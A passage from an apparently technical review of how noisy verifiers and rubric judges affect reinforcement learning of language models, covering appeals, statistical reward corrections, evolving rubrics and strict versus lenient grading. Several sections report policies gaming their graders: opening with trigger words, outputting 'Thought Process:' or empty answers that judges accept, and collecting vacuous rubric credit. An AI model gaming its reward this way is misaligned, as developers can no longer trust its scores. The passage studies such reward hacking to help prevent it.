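The largest gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. A language model graded that test, but Prime Verifier graded the other three and could still reject correct answers in unusual formats, which may hide part of the benefit. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is a single question. All the training problems had also produced false negatives before, and a more typical mix would have fewer to correct.

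Appeals of this kind restore credit to valid answers that nobody listed, but those answers are different ways of writing a known result, which is the easiest form of the problem.

### Rechecking only a tenth

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from appeals. They used the *TinyV* model to recheck a random 10 per cent of a matcher's rejections and trained four policies. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last column adds a statistical correction, explained below.

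| Policy | Before training | Matcher alone | Model judge alone | Matcher and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone improved on the matcher for only one of the four policies. They changed few rewards. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 8.1 per cent of rollouts went to appeal and 22.9 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so fewer than 2 per cent of rollouts gained credit. This explains why the effect was small, but not why appeals would do worse than the matcher. Some of the answers that gained credit on appeal may have been wrong.

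Choosing at random which rejections to appeal may also have done harm. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt give the same correct answer and the matcher rejects them all. Without appeals, the rewards are equal and the prompt has no effect. If one of the eight wins an appeal, its advantage becomes +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training favours one rollout over seven that are just as good. A system could avoid this by applying a successful appeal to every rollout in the group with the same final answer.

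For all four policies, using a model judge on every answer was worse than using the matcher. On a sample of 500 answers, the matcher wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. These results support keeping the matcher as the first grader and trusting its acceptances.

### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

Random appeals give an estimate of the false-negative rate even if they don't change any rewards. In the earlier audit example, a grader accepted 3,000 of 5,000 responses and rejected 2,000. If a second model rechecks a random 200 of the rejections and passes 18, the estimated number of wrongly rejected responses is 18/0.1 = 180. Cai and colleagues treat all accepted responses as valid, which here gives a false-negative rate of 180/3,180, or 5.7 per cent. They update the estimate at every training step and smooth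 it over time, since the rate can change as the policy does. The estimate depends on the second model's accuracy, because each wrong answer that model passes adds ten to the estimated number of false negatives.

Their *backward correction* uses the error rates to work out what the reward would have been on average without errors. Let r be the observed reward, 1 or 0, and let a and b again be the false-negative and false-positive rates. The corrected reward is

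(r − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the grader rejects 20 per cent of valid answers (a = 0.2) and accepts 10 per cent of invalid ones (b = 0.1), an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a valid answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for an invalid one. These are the rewards a perfect grader would give. But the correction is right only on average, and a valid answer that the grader rejects still gets −0.14.

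As the error rates rise, the denominator shrinks and the corrected rewards become more extreme. With a denominator of 0.3, the reward gap between an accepted and a rejected answer is 3.3 instead of 1, and any mistake in the estimated rates has a larger effect on the rewards. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates, performance fell when the estimates were too high.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, a. It multiplies each rollout's update by a if the grader accepted the rollout and by −(1 − a) if it rejected it. With the same error rates (0.2 for false negatives and 0.1 for false positives), these multipliers are +0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a valid answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for an invalid one. Updates for valid answers cancel out on average, while updates for invalid answers make them less likely, which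 shifts probability towards the valid ones. Wrong estimates of a did little damage in the tests.

Neither correction works in standard GRPO. Both multiply the reward by a constant or add a constant to it, and GRPO cancels such changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the standard deviation. For the backward correction they subtract the average of the other rollouts' rewards, and for the forward correction they subtract nothing.

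It is unclear why the corrections help at all. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but more weakly. With fixed error rates, the backward correction then amounts to taking a larger step. The forward correction amounts to subtracting a constant from the reward, which, as Cai and colleagues note, doesn't change the average update, leaving aside practical details such as clipping. Yet the measured gains are large. The collapse in Llama-3.2-3B's ARC-Challenge score, mentioned earlier, came from this study's uncorrected training, and with either correction the score stayed at about 74. Much of the benefit may come from dropping the division or from a different balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model. A run that made those changes without using any error rates would show how much of the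 benefit comes from them.

It is also unclear how much the forward correction contributes to the success in the table's last column. According to one part of the paper, the second model's verdicts are used there only to estimate the error rate, but according to another, they are also used to restore rewards.

### When the error depends on the kind of answer

Both corrections use one false-negative rate for all valid answers. In the earlier example, the policy solves triangle problems correctly by Heron's formula 40 per cent of the time and by the height 10 per cent of the time, and the grader rejects every height solution but makes no other mistakes. Its false-negative rate is 20 per cent and its false-positive rate is zero, so the backward correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and rejected answers a reward of 0. The table shows each answer's reward or multiplier minus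 the average.

| Answer | Perfect grader | No correction | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by Heron | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Correct, by the height | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The correction gives the missing credit to the Heron solutions, which already had full marks, and pushes the height solutions down slightly harder than before, even though the average corrected reward of 0.5 equals the share of valid answers. Measuring the false-negative rate separately for height solutions would not help, because that rate is 100 per cent, which makes the denominator for those answers zero. The grader's verdicts contain no information about which height solutions are valid, so no formula can recover it.

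Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When the grader's errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness, their derivation leaves an extra term, the covariance between those errors and the direction of the update. They advise combining the correction with a better grader or with error rates that vary between answers.

They also tested a milder case, in which the grader wrongly rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45 per cent in riskier ones, such as decimals. It accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers in any format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction. So the corrections can help when errors depend on format. However, even in the riskier formats, correct answers earned the reward 55 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent,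 whereas correct answers that use a method the grader always rejects would never earn it.

Rubric rewards are usually fractions, so the formula would have to apply to each yes-or-no criterion before the weighted sum. It would then divide each verdict by its reward gain. Fan and colleagues did something similar when they equalised the gains, and they ranked fewer groups correctly. The error rates would measure how often the judge misapplies a criterion. If the judge never misreads the line about Heron's formula, its error rates on that line are zero, and the correction would leave B's score at 0.4.

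### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria to a rubric at every training step.

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and an earlier version writes eight more. The earlier version can be the original model or the policy from the previous step.
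2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, lists meaningful differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the current responses with the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response gets nothing extra for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. OnlineRubrics can detect and reward this addition, which the rubric's author did not foresee.

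A response that uses a different test gains less. Suppose it correctly recommends hydrogencarbonate indicator, which turns from red to yellow in carbon dioxide. It scores 0 under the original rubric. If a comparison adds a criterion worth 5 points for stating what the user should see, the indicator response scores 5/14, or 0.36, while the limewater response still scores 1. The new criterion narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because OnlineRubrics neither removes nor broadens the old criterion.

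The paper's theoretical argument has the same limit, because it assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there. The argument shows that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding them should help.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a general and a scientific set of prompts, both with human-written rubrics. These are the results with those rubrics alone and with added criteria from comparisons against the previous step's policy.

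| Test | Human-written rubric | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts, rubric score | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Scientific prompts, rubric score | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2 | 38.1 |

On AlpacaEval, which compares responses to general instructions, adjusting for length cuts the gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers probably account for much of it. Comparing pairs of responses also worked better than drawing criteria from single responses, which gave 48.1 on AlpacaEval and 51.1 on Arena-Hard. The tests do not measure whether valid alternatives gained credit. The two rubric scores use only the human-written criteria, so they would still penalise any alternative that those criteria exclude.

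The researchers found that many of the added criteria required evidence, practicality, organisation or careful treatment of uncertainty. They conclude that the method tends to expand and strengthen rubrics. For most responses, then, it mainly adds demands. The additions also cost money, since each prompt needs eight comparisons at every step and the general rubrics grow from about 10 criteria to about 18.

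*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that searches for sources and writes long, cited reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write permanent criteria for most prompts. At each training step, it reads all the policy's responses and the material retrieved for them, then writes two kinds of temporary criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant knowledge that the rubric lacks, while negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

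The positive criteria can credit an unforeseen answer in the same step it appears. If one rollout finds an important study that the rubric's writer missed, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for it. But that criterion also lowers the relative score of any rollout that reached a sound conclusion from other studies.

The rule for discarding temporary criteria could make this worse. The system removes any criterion on which all rollouts get the same score, then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the triangle problem with sound methods, four using Heron's formula and four using the height, and six of the eight get 84. The standard deviations for three possible criteria would be as follows.

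| Criterion | Rollouts that meet it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Heron's formula | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Gives 84 as the answer | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Uses a sound method | 8 of 8 | 0 |

The system ranks the rigid criterion highest and removes the one that accepts both methods. It would remove the rigid one only once all rollouts used Heron's formula or none did. A criterion with a high standard deviation separates responses, but not necessarily good ones from bad ones.

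The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four long-answer tests rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning. The training also included rewards for format, searching and citations, so the gain can't be attributed to the evolving criteria alone. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours.

To restore full credit, a system would need to delete or broaden existing criteria as well as add new ones. It could use the test from *Rubrics on Trial* to do this during training. When a low-scoring rollout looks sound, a model could edit the rollout to satisfy the criterion it failed, then check whether the edit improves it. No experiment described here has tried this.

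### What would have to hold for rubrics

Appeals and statistical corrections have worked in mathematics under conditions that rubric grading often lacks.

The second grader needs information that the first one missed. In mathematics, it can recognise that the final answer is equal to the reference answer. With a rubric, the reference answer may be the source of the rigid criterion, so a second grader that relies on it may repeat the mistake. The second grader also has to decide from the prompt whether answer B does what the user asked, because rechecking whether B applies Heron's formula would only confirm that it does not. On medical or legal questions, that decision may require an expert.

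A rubric also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection and what reward a successful appeal should bring. A reward of 1 is reasonable for B's triangle answer but too generous for a long medical answer that uses a valid unlisted treatment and leaves out a warning. It is better to remove the criteria that the appeal found unfair and recompute the score. If the system removes the two method criteria for the whole triangle group, the advantages become +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D.

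Rechecking only the rejections also requires the first grader's acceptances to be reliable, as the matcher's were in the sample of 500 answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric judges often pass criteria that a response does not meet, and this method would not correct those mistakes.

Finally, labels are harder to get for rubrics than for final answers. Language models could label hundreds of thousands of examples for *TinyV* because comparing two final answers is easy. Models agree much less about whether a criterion is unfair, so a small appeal judge for rubrics would probably need experts to label its training examples.

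### Which rejections to recheck

Rechecking every rejection is practical when the second grader is as small as the *TinyV* model. A large model or a person should first recheck the rejections where a mistake would do the most damage. The table shows how the advantage of one rejected answer in a group of eight changes when the second grader accepts it, if rewards are either 1 or 0.

| Other answers accepted | Advantage before appeal | Advantage after appeal |
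|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 4 of 7 | −1.00 | +0.77 |
| 7 of 7 | −2.65 | 0 |

A successful appeal changes the advantage most when the grader has rejected either one answer in a group or all of them. A lone rejection is a particularly good candidate for appeal, because the policy can clearly solve the problem and the rejected answer is quite likely to be valid. When the grader has rejected the whole group, most of the answers may be wrong, but one successful appeal gives the prompt a training signal it otherwise lacked. With rubrics, answers that score low but are rated highly by a judge without the rubric are also good candidates.

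Selecting rejections this way would bias the estimate of the false-negative rate unless the system records each response's chance of selection. A successful appeal then counts as one false negative if the response was certain to be rechecked, and as ten if its chance was one in ten. Every rejection needs some chance of selection, or some categories of error will go undetected.

### Leaving doubtful rollouts out

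If a second opinion is unavailable or inconclusive, a system can drop the rollout from the update. In the first triangle group, removing B before computing the mean gives A an advantage of +1.14, C +0.16 and D −1.30. B no longer gets a negative advantage, and C's undeserved positive advantage shrinks from +0.28 to +0.16. Setting B's advantage to zero but keeping its reward in the mean would leave C at +0.28, so the system should remove B before it computes the mean.

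Leaving B out only partly protects the height method. Training still makes Heron solutions more likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses must become less likely. If all height solutions are doubtful and the system always excludes them, the height method will probably still become less common, only more slowly.

Excluding prompts that are hard to grade can also make training less effective. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions whose answers are easy to check. It scored 53.0 per cent on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6 per cent after training on the harder-to-check questions with the same imperfect matcher. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a policy can learn more from hard-to-check questions, even when they are graded badly, than from easy-to-check ones.

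### When to regrade stored responses

A rubric revision should apply to every rollout in a group. If the judge scores A, C and D with the old triangle rubric and B with a new one, part of the difference in their rewards comes from the change of rubric. The system therefore needs to regrade any rollouts it has already scored for that prompt but not yet used.

GRPO normally uses a rollout for one round of updates and then discards it. Regrading older rollouts does not reverse those updates, and it affects the policy only if the developer trains on the rollouts again, for example by fine-tuning. If the policy has stopped using the triangle's height, it will produce no height solutions for a corrected rubric to reward. The developer could then return to an earlier checkpoint or fine-tune the policy on stored height solutions that the new rubric accepts.

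Old scores can also affect which prompts the policy trains on. Many systems drop prompts on which every rollout is marked wrong. In the *TinyV* experiment, such a filter would initially have dropped about half of the prompts, though the policy had already solved about three in ten of those. After correcting a grader, a developer should regrade stored responses to the dropped prompts, or sample new ones, before concluding that the prompts are too hard.

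Changing the criteria also makes reward curves hard to interpret, since a stricter rubric can lower the average reward even if the responses have improved. Rezaei and colleagues tracked progress on separate prompts whose rubrics never changed. A developer correcting unfair criteria would need to correct the rubrics for those prompts too, then regrade responses saved from earlier checkpoints so that all scores use the same standard.

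## When does a more lenient grader start rewarding bad answers?

An appeal judge that restores credit to good answers will also pass some bad ones, and most rejected answers are bad. In the audit example, a grader rejected 2,000 responses, 180 of them valid. Suppose an appeal judge accepts 90 per cent of the valid responses and 5 per cent of the other 1,820. It would restore credit to 162 valid responses and 91 invalid ones, so 36 per cent of the responses it accepts would be invalid.

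Adding appeals lowers the grader's overall false-negative rate from 5.9 to 0.6 per cent and raises its false-positive rate from 7.6 to 12.2 per cent. If the errors are random, the two changes almost cancel out, and the share of the training signal that remains rises only from 86 to 87 per cent. If the appeal judge accepted more than about 5.8 per cent of the invalid responses, the signal would be weaker than without appeals.

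Real judges can be much more lenient than this. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges correctly identified more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gupta and Joshi report on a stricter grader, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. The table applies these rates to the 2,000 rejections only as an illustration, because the tasks differ.

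| Appeal judge | Valid responses restored | Invalid responses accepted | Undeserved share | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | n/a | 86% |
| Recognises 90%, wrongly accepts 5% | 162 | 91 | 36% | 87% |
| Recognises 61%, wrongly accepts 2% | 109 | 36 | 25% | 88% |
| Recognises 96%, wrongly accepts 75% | 173 | 1,365 | 89% | 23% |

The strict judge leaves slightly more signal than the invented one, although it misses two in five of the valid answers.

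The undeserved share of restored credit also depends on how often the policy's responses are valid. When 500 of the 5,000 responses were valid, the grader rejected 30 valid responses and 4,157 invalid ones. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of those valid responses and 5 per cent of the invalid ones would restore credit to 27 and 208 respectively, so 89 per cent of the restored credit would be undeserved. With 4,500 valid responses, the undeserved share would be 9 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same effect on benchmark scores. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent and understates it when the true figure is above that.

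### Why the policy finds the judge's weak spots

The 5 per cent false-positive rate used so far would stay fixed if the judge erred at random, but a real judge's mistakes usually have something in common. For example, it might pass any wrong answer that claims to use "an equivalent standard method". If one rollout in a group makes that claim and wins its appeal while the others fail, the update makes the claim more likely in later rollouts. The judge's false-positive rate then rises even though the judge has not changed. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive.

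Egashira and colleagues made the verifier in their arithmetic experiments accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept its correct working, but when it was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi's review gives final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a perfect verifier. They report that the damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much reward it gained by using it. The model did not learn to exploit a word that earned false credit only half the time.

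The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to training. Training plateaued with a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number. A verifier that tolerated larger errors on one side than the other had a lower error rate but caused training to collapse, presumably because the policy could learn to aim away from the correct number.

Language-model judges have weak spots like this even when nobody plants them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge gave credit for generic phrases that introduce reasoning, and after training, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

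### Credit for content that is missing

Rubric judges are less likely to pass an empty response, but a policy can still learn which criteria they apply loosely. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded responses to 300 test prompts. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited rubric weight that all three panel judges reject. It probably understates exploitation because the rejection must be unanimous.

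| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy's answers did not actually meet most of the rubric criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, that policy's medical score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

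The researchers sorted 53,447 of the undeserved credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a compound requirement. In 35 per cent, it treated something unstated as if the response had said it, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The last two errors resemble what a fair judge has to do with an unexpected answer. It has to infer that "take your last tablet on Sunday evening" meets a requirement to stop at least two days before a Thursday operation, or judge that using a triangle's height works as well as using Heron's formula. Telling the judge to be generous about inferences or substitutes would encourage errors it already makes often.

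*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for a high score on a criterion when the response lacks the required content. In its example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says that guidelines differ between regions and gets the credit without asking any questions.

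To test how common this is, they had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion, removing everything that met the criterion but leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit to 82.0 per cent of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 removed the general statements instead, the two judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the credits. Removing the required content therefore had a larger effect, but a surprisingly small one. This result assumes that GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content.

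One such mistake can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four rollouts score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0.3 of the second rollout's score is vacuous credit. Its score is 0.025 above the group mean. Without the vacuous credit, it would score 0.2, which is 0.2 below the new mean.

### A strict judge with an incomplete rubric

Stricter judging does not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. Panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

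The rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses grew longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric are models with their own biases, but it suggests that adding a criterion for every good idea a response might contain has a drawback, because each new criterion encourages longer responses.

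In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tried to reduce the reward for such habits by leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All rollouts of a prompt were graded on the same selection. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward on the steps that omit that criterion. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded responses to prompts from other benchmarks.

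When the 8-billion-parameter medical model was trained without dropout, Claude's score for it peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows Claude's scores, with the late figures averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
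| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and each setting had only one run. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy second judge, and Claude cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropping groups of similar criteria worked better than dropping single criteria, because a near-duplicate of a single dropped criterion could still reward the same habit.

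Dropout, which removes rubric lines at random, does little for a valid answer the rubric did not anticipate. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout on average shrinks every advantage by the same factor. For example, a line requiring Heron's formula for a triangle's area would be absent from half the updates but would penalise answers that use the triangle's height in the rest, so on average training would still push the model away from the height method.

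Yang, Guo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all lenient. It passed many criteria that Claude failed, but the reverse happened on at most 3.1 per cent of criteria. If that is typical, unusual answers are graded unfairly mainly because of what the criteria demand, so it is better to loosen the criteria and keep the judge strict.

### A leaky grader that did little harm

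False positives do not always ruin training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the test suite for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. People use this suite as a grader, though it has only about three tests per problem and lets many wrong programs through. An extended version has about 105 different tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, with five runs of 400 steps for each suite, after preregistering the design and main analyses.

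The lenient suite raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems graded with the extended tests, the model trained on the stricter suite scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the lenient suite. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the largest loss Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Of these, 47.6 per cent were verifiably wrong, with an interval of 36 to 61 per cent. The other failures had causes that included extended tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the problem did not allow, and time limits. The stricter grader therefore rejected some correct programs, and a developer who counted every disagreement as the lenient grader's mistake would have roughly doubled the true number of such mistakes.

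The wrong programs did no measurable damage, probably because they shared no common trick. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. A wrong program earned the same reward as a right one in the same group, so the update did not favour the wrong one. In about 12 per cent of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured wrong code, but the share of such groups didn't grow. It also didn't grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of about four points.

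The finding covers short programs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger policy might find tricks that these models did not. A language-model judge can also be tricked in more ways than a fixed set of tests, because the same persuasive wording can work on every prompt.

### When each error costs more

The argument for strict rubrics is that accepting bad answers can do more harm than rejecting valid ones. If a grader systematically rejects a valid format, the policy can usually switch to an accepted one and keep learning, whereas a policy whose grader systematically accepts a bad answer can switch to that answer and stop learning. Random false positives also seem to do slightly more harm than random false negatives. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, with 30 per cent of the signal left in both cases, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and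 16.0 when most were false negatives.

The argument for a more lenient grader is that a policy can stop using some valid methods without becoming less accurate, and that strict grading protects quality only if the rubric's criteria are correct.

How much risk to accept depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a rejected answer is valid, let L be the cost of leaving a valid answer rejected and let M be the cost of accepting an invalid one. Restoring credit is worthwhile on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)M, which means

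p > M / (L + M)

In the invented case, 64 per cent of the answers that won their appeals were valid. Accepting such answers makes sense if a false acceptance does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a false rejection. If a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm, more than 95 per cent of them have to be valid.

Drug doses and emergency instructions need strict grading. A response that gives the wrong dose should fail however sensible the rest is, and an unfamiliar dose should earn credit only if a clinician or a reliable source supports it. Sometimes the method matters too. Scale Labs reported in August 2026 on CliniCARE-Bench, which tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of the systems' correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A criterion that forbids this investigation is strict but not rigid, because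 the restriction comes from the task.

A grader can be most lenient, with the least risk, on problems that have many methods and one checkable answer. If a program confirms the answer, say an area of 84, the grader can ignore how the solver reached it. The remaining false positives are correct answers reached by bad reasoning, such as multiplying 14 by 6 for no reason. They matter if the developer wants to train sound reasoning, but hardly at all if only correct answers are needed.

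In open-ended writing, it is harder to tell whether strict or lenient grading does more harm. Wrongly rejecting a good story is probably worse than overrating a mediocre one, because a single undeserved mark does little harm, while a rubric that expects a particular plot can make every story alike. But without firm criteria, a judge can easily end up rewarding length and polish. A sensible compromise is to leave the content open and keep firm limits on padding, repetition and departures from the request. None of these experiments directly measured the harm from either error in writing tasks.

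### Loosening a criterion without opening it

A judge that credits an alternative should quote the passage that does what the prompt asks, and a program can confirm that the passage is in the response. In *MetaRubric*, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the response and permitted sources support it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores. A vague remark about regional guidelines then earns little, because the response doesn't include the question about location.

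Removing these checks lowered scores on two medical benchmarks by 1.22 and 2.59 points, in single runs. The complete method beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, but beat the best alternative training algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, so better grading may account for only part of the gain over GRPO. A quotation also shows only that a claim is present, so someone still has to check whether it is correct, as with the multiplication error in Answer C.

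A second appeal judge helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two independent judges each accepted 90 per cent of valid responses and 5 per cent of invalid ones, both would accept 146 of the 180 valid responses and about 5 of the invalid ones. Requiring both to accept would cut the invalid share of accepted responses from 36 to 3 per cent. In practice, models make many of the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

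**The essential criteria should stay fixed.** The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also gives no reward to a response that only partly meets two essential criteria, so extra material cannot compensate. Where possible, a model only extracts a value from the response, without access to the target, and a program compares the two. For the triangle, the model would extract the area and the program would check whether it is 84. The model would still extract 86 from answer C, however persuasive the surrounding text, and the answer would fail the check.

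A fixed criterion must be something the task itself requires, or the gate will fail valid answers that don't meet it. *MetaRubric* has a similar weakness. It rewords unclear criteria during training, but a reviewing model must confirm that each new version preserves the original requirement. This check stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it would also stop anyone from removing an unnecessary requirement, such as the line about Heron's formula. An expert should therefore decide which criteria are essential before any are fixed.

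**Each edit needs testing on bad answers too.** An edit that gives credit to a good answer can look harmless and still change how a judge treats other responses. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking refinements that kept the same criteria and passed standard validation reduced a judge's accuracy in particular target domains by up to 27.9 per cent, while scores on the validation benchmark stayed about the same. Models trained on the judge's preferences acquired its bias. Some of *RubricCraft*'s automatic repairs also made a rubric worse.

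Such a test might use the chest-pain criterion. Suppose a developer writes two alternatives to the requirement for a Brazilian number, and a strict judge applies each to four responses for a user in Japan.

| Response | Original: gives 191, 192 or 193 | "Addresses emergency numbers" | "Tells the user to call 119 now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "Call 119 now" | fail | pass | pass |
| Bad: "Call 192 now" | pass | pass | fail |
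| Bad: "Emergency numbers vary by country" | fail | pass | fail |
| Bad: "Call 119 if it still hurts tomorrow" | fail | pass | fail |

Tested only on the good response, the two new wordings look equally successful.

Measuring how often a judge accepts bad answers takes more than a handful of them. If a judge accepts none of 60 independent bad answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on its false-positive rate is still about 5 per cent, the rate assumed in the invented case. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300, again with none accepted. The test set should include near misses, confident nonsense and good answers with the required content deleted. Developers should also check the results for each subject separately, because an average can hide a large loss in one of them.

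Zhang's experiment suggests that developers may be able to predict before training where a lenient grader will reward bad answers. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the lenient test suite but failed the strict one. Problems with more of these programs also tended to have more of them rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could likewise grade stored responses with the old and new rubrics and have an expert read the ones whose grades differ.

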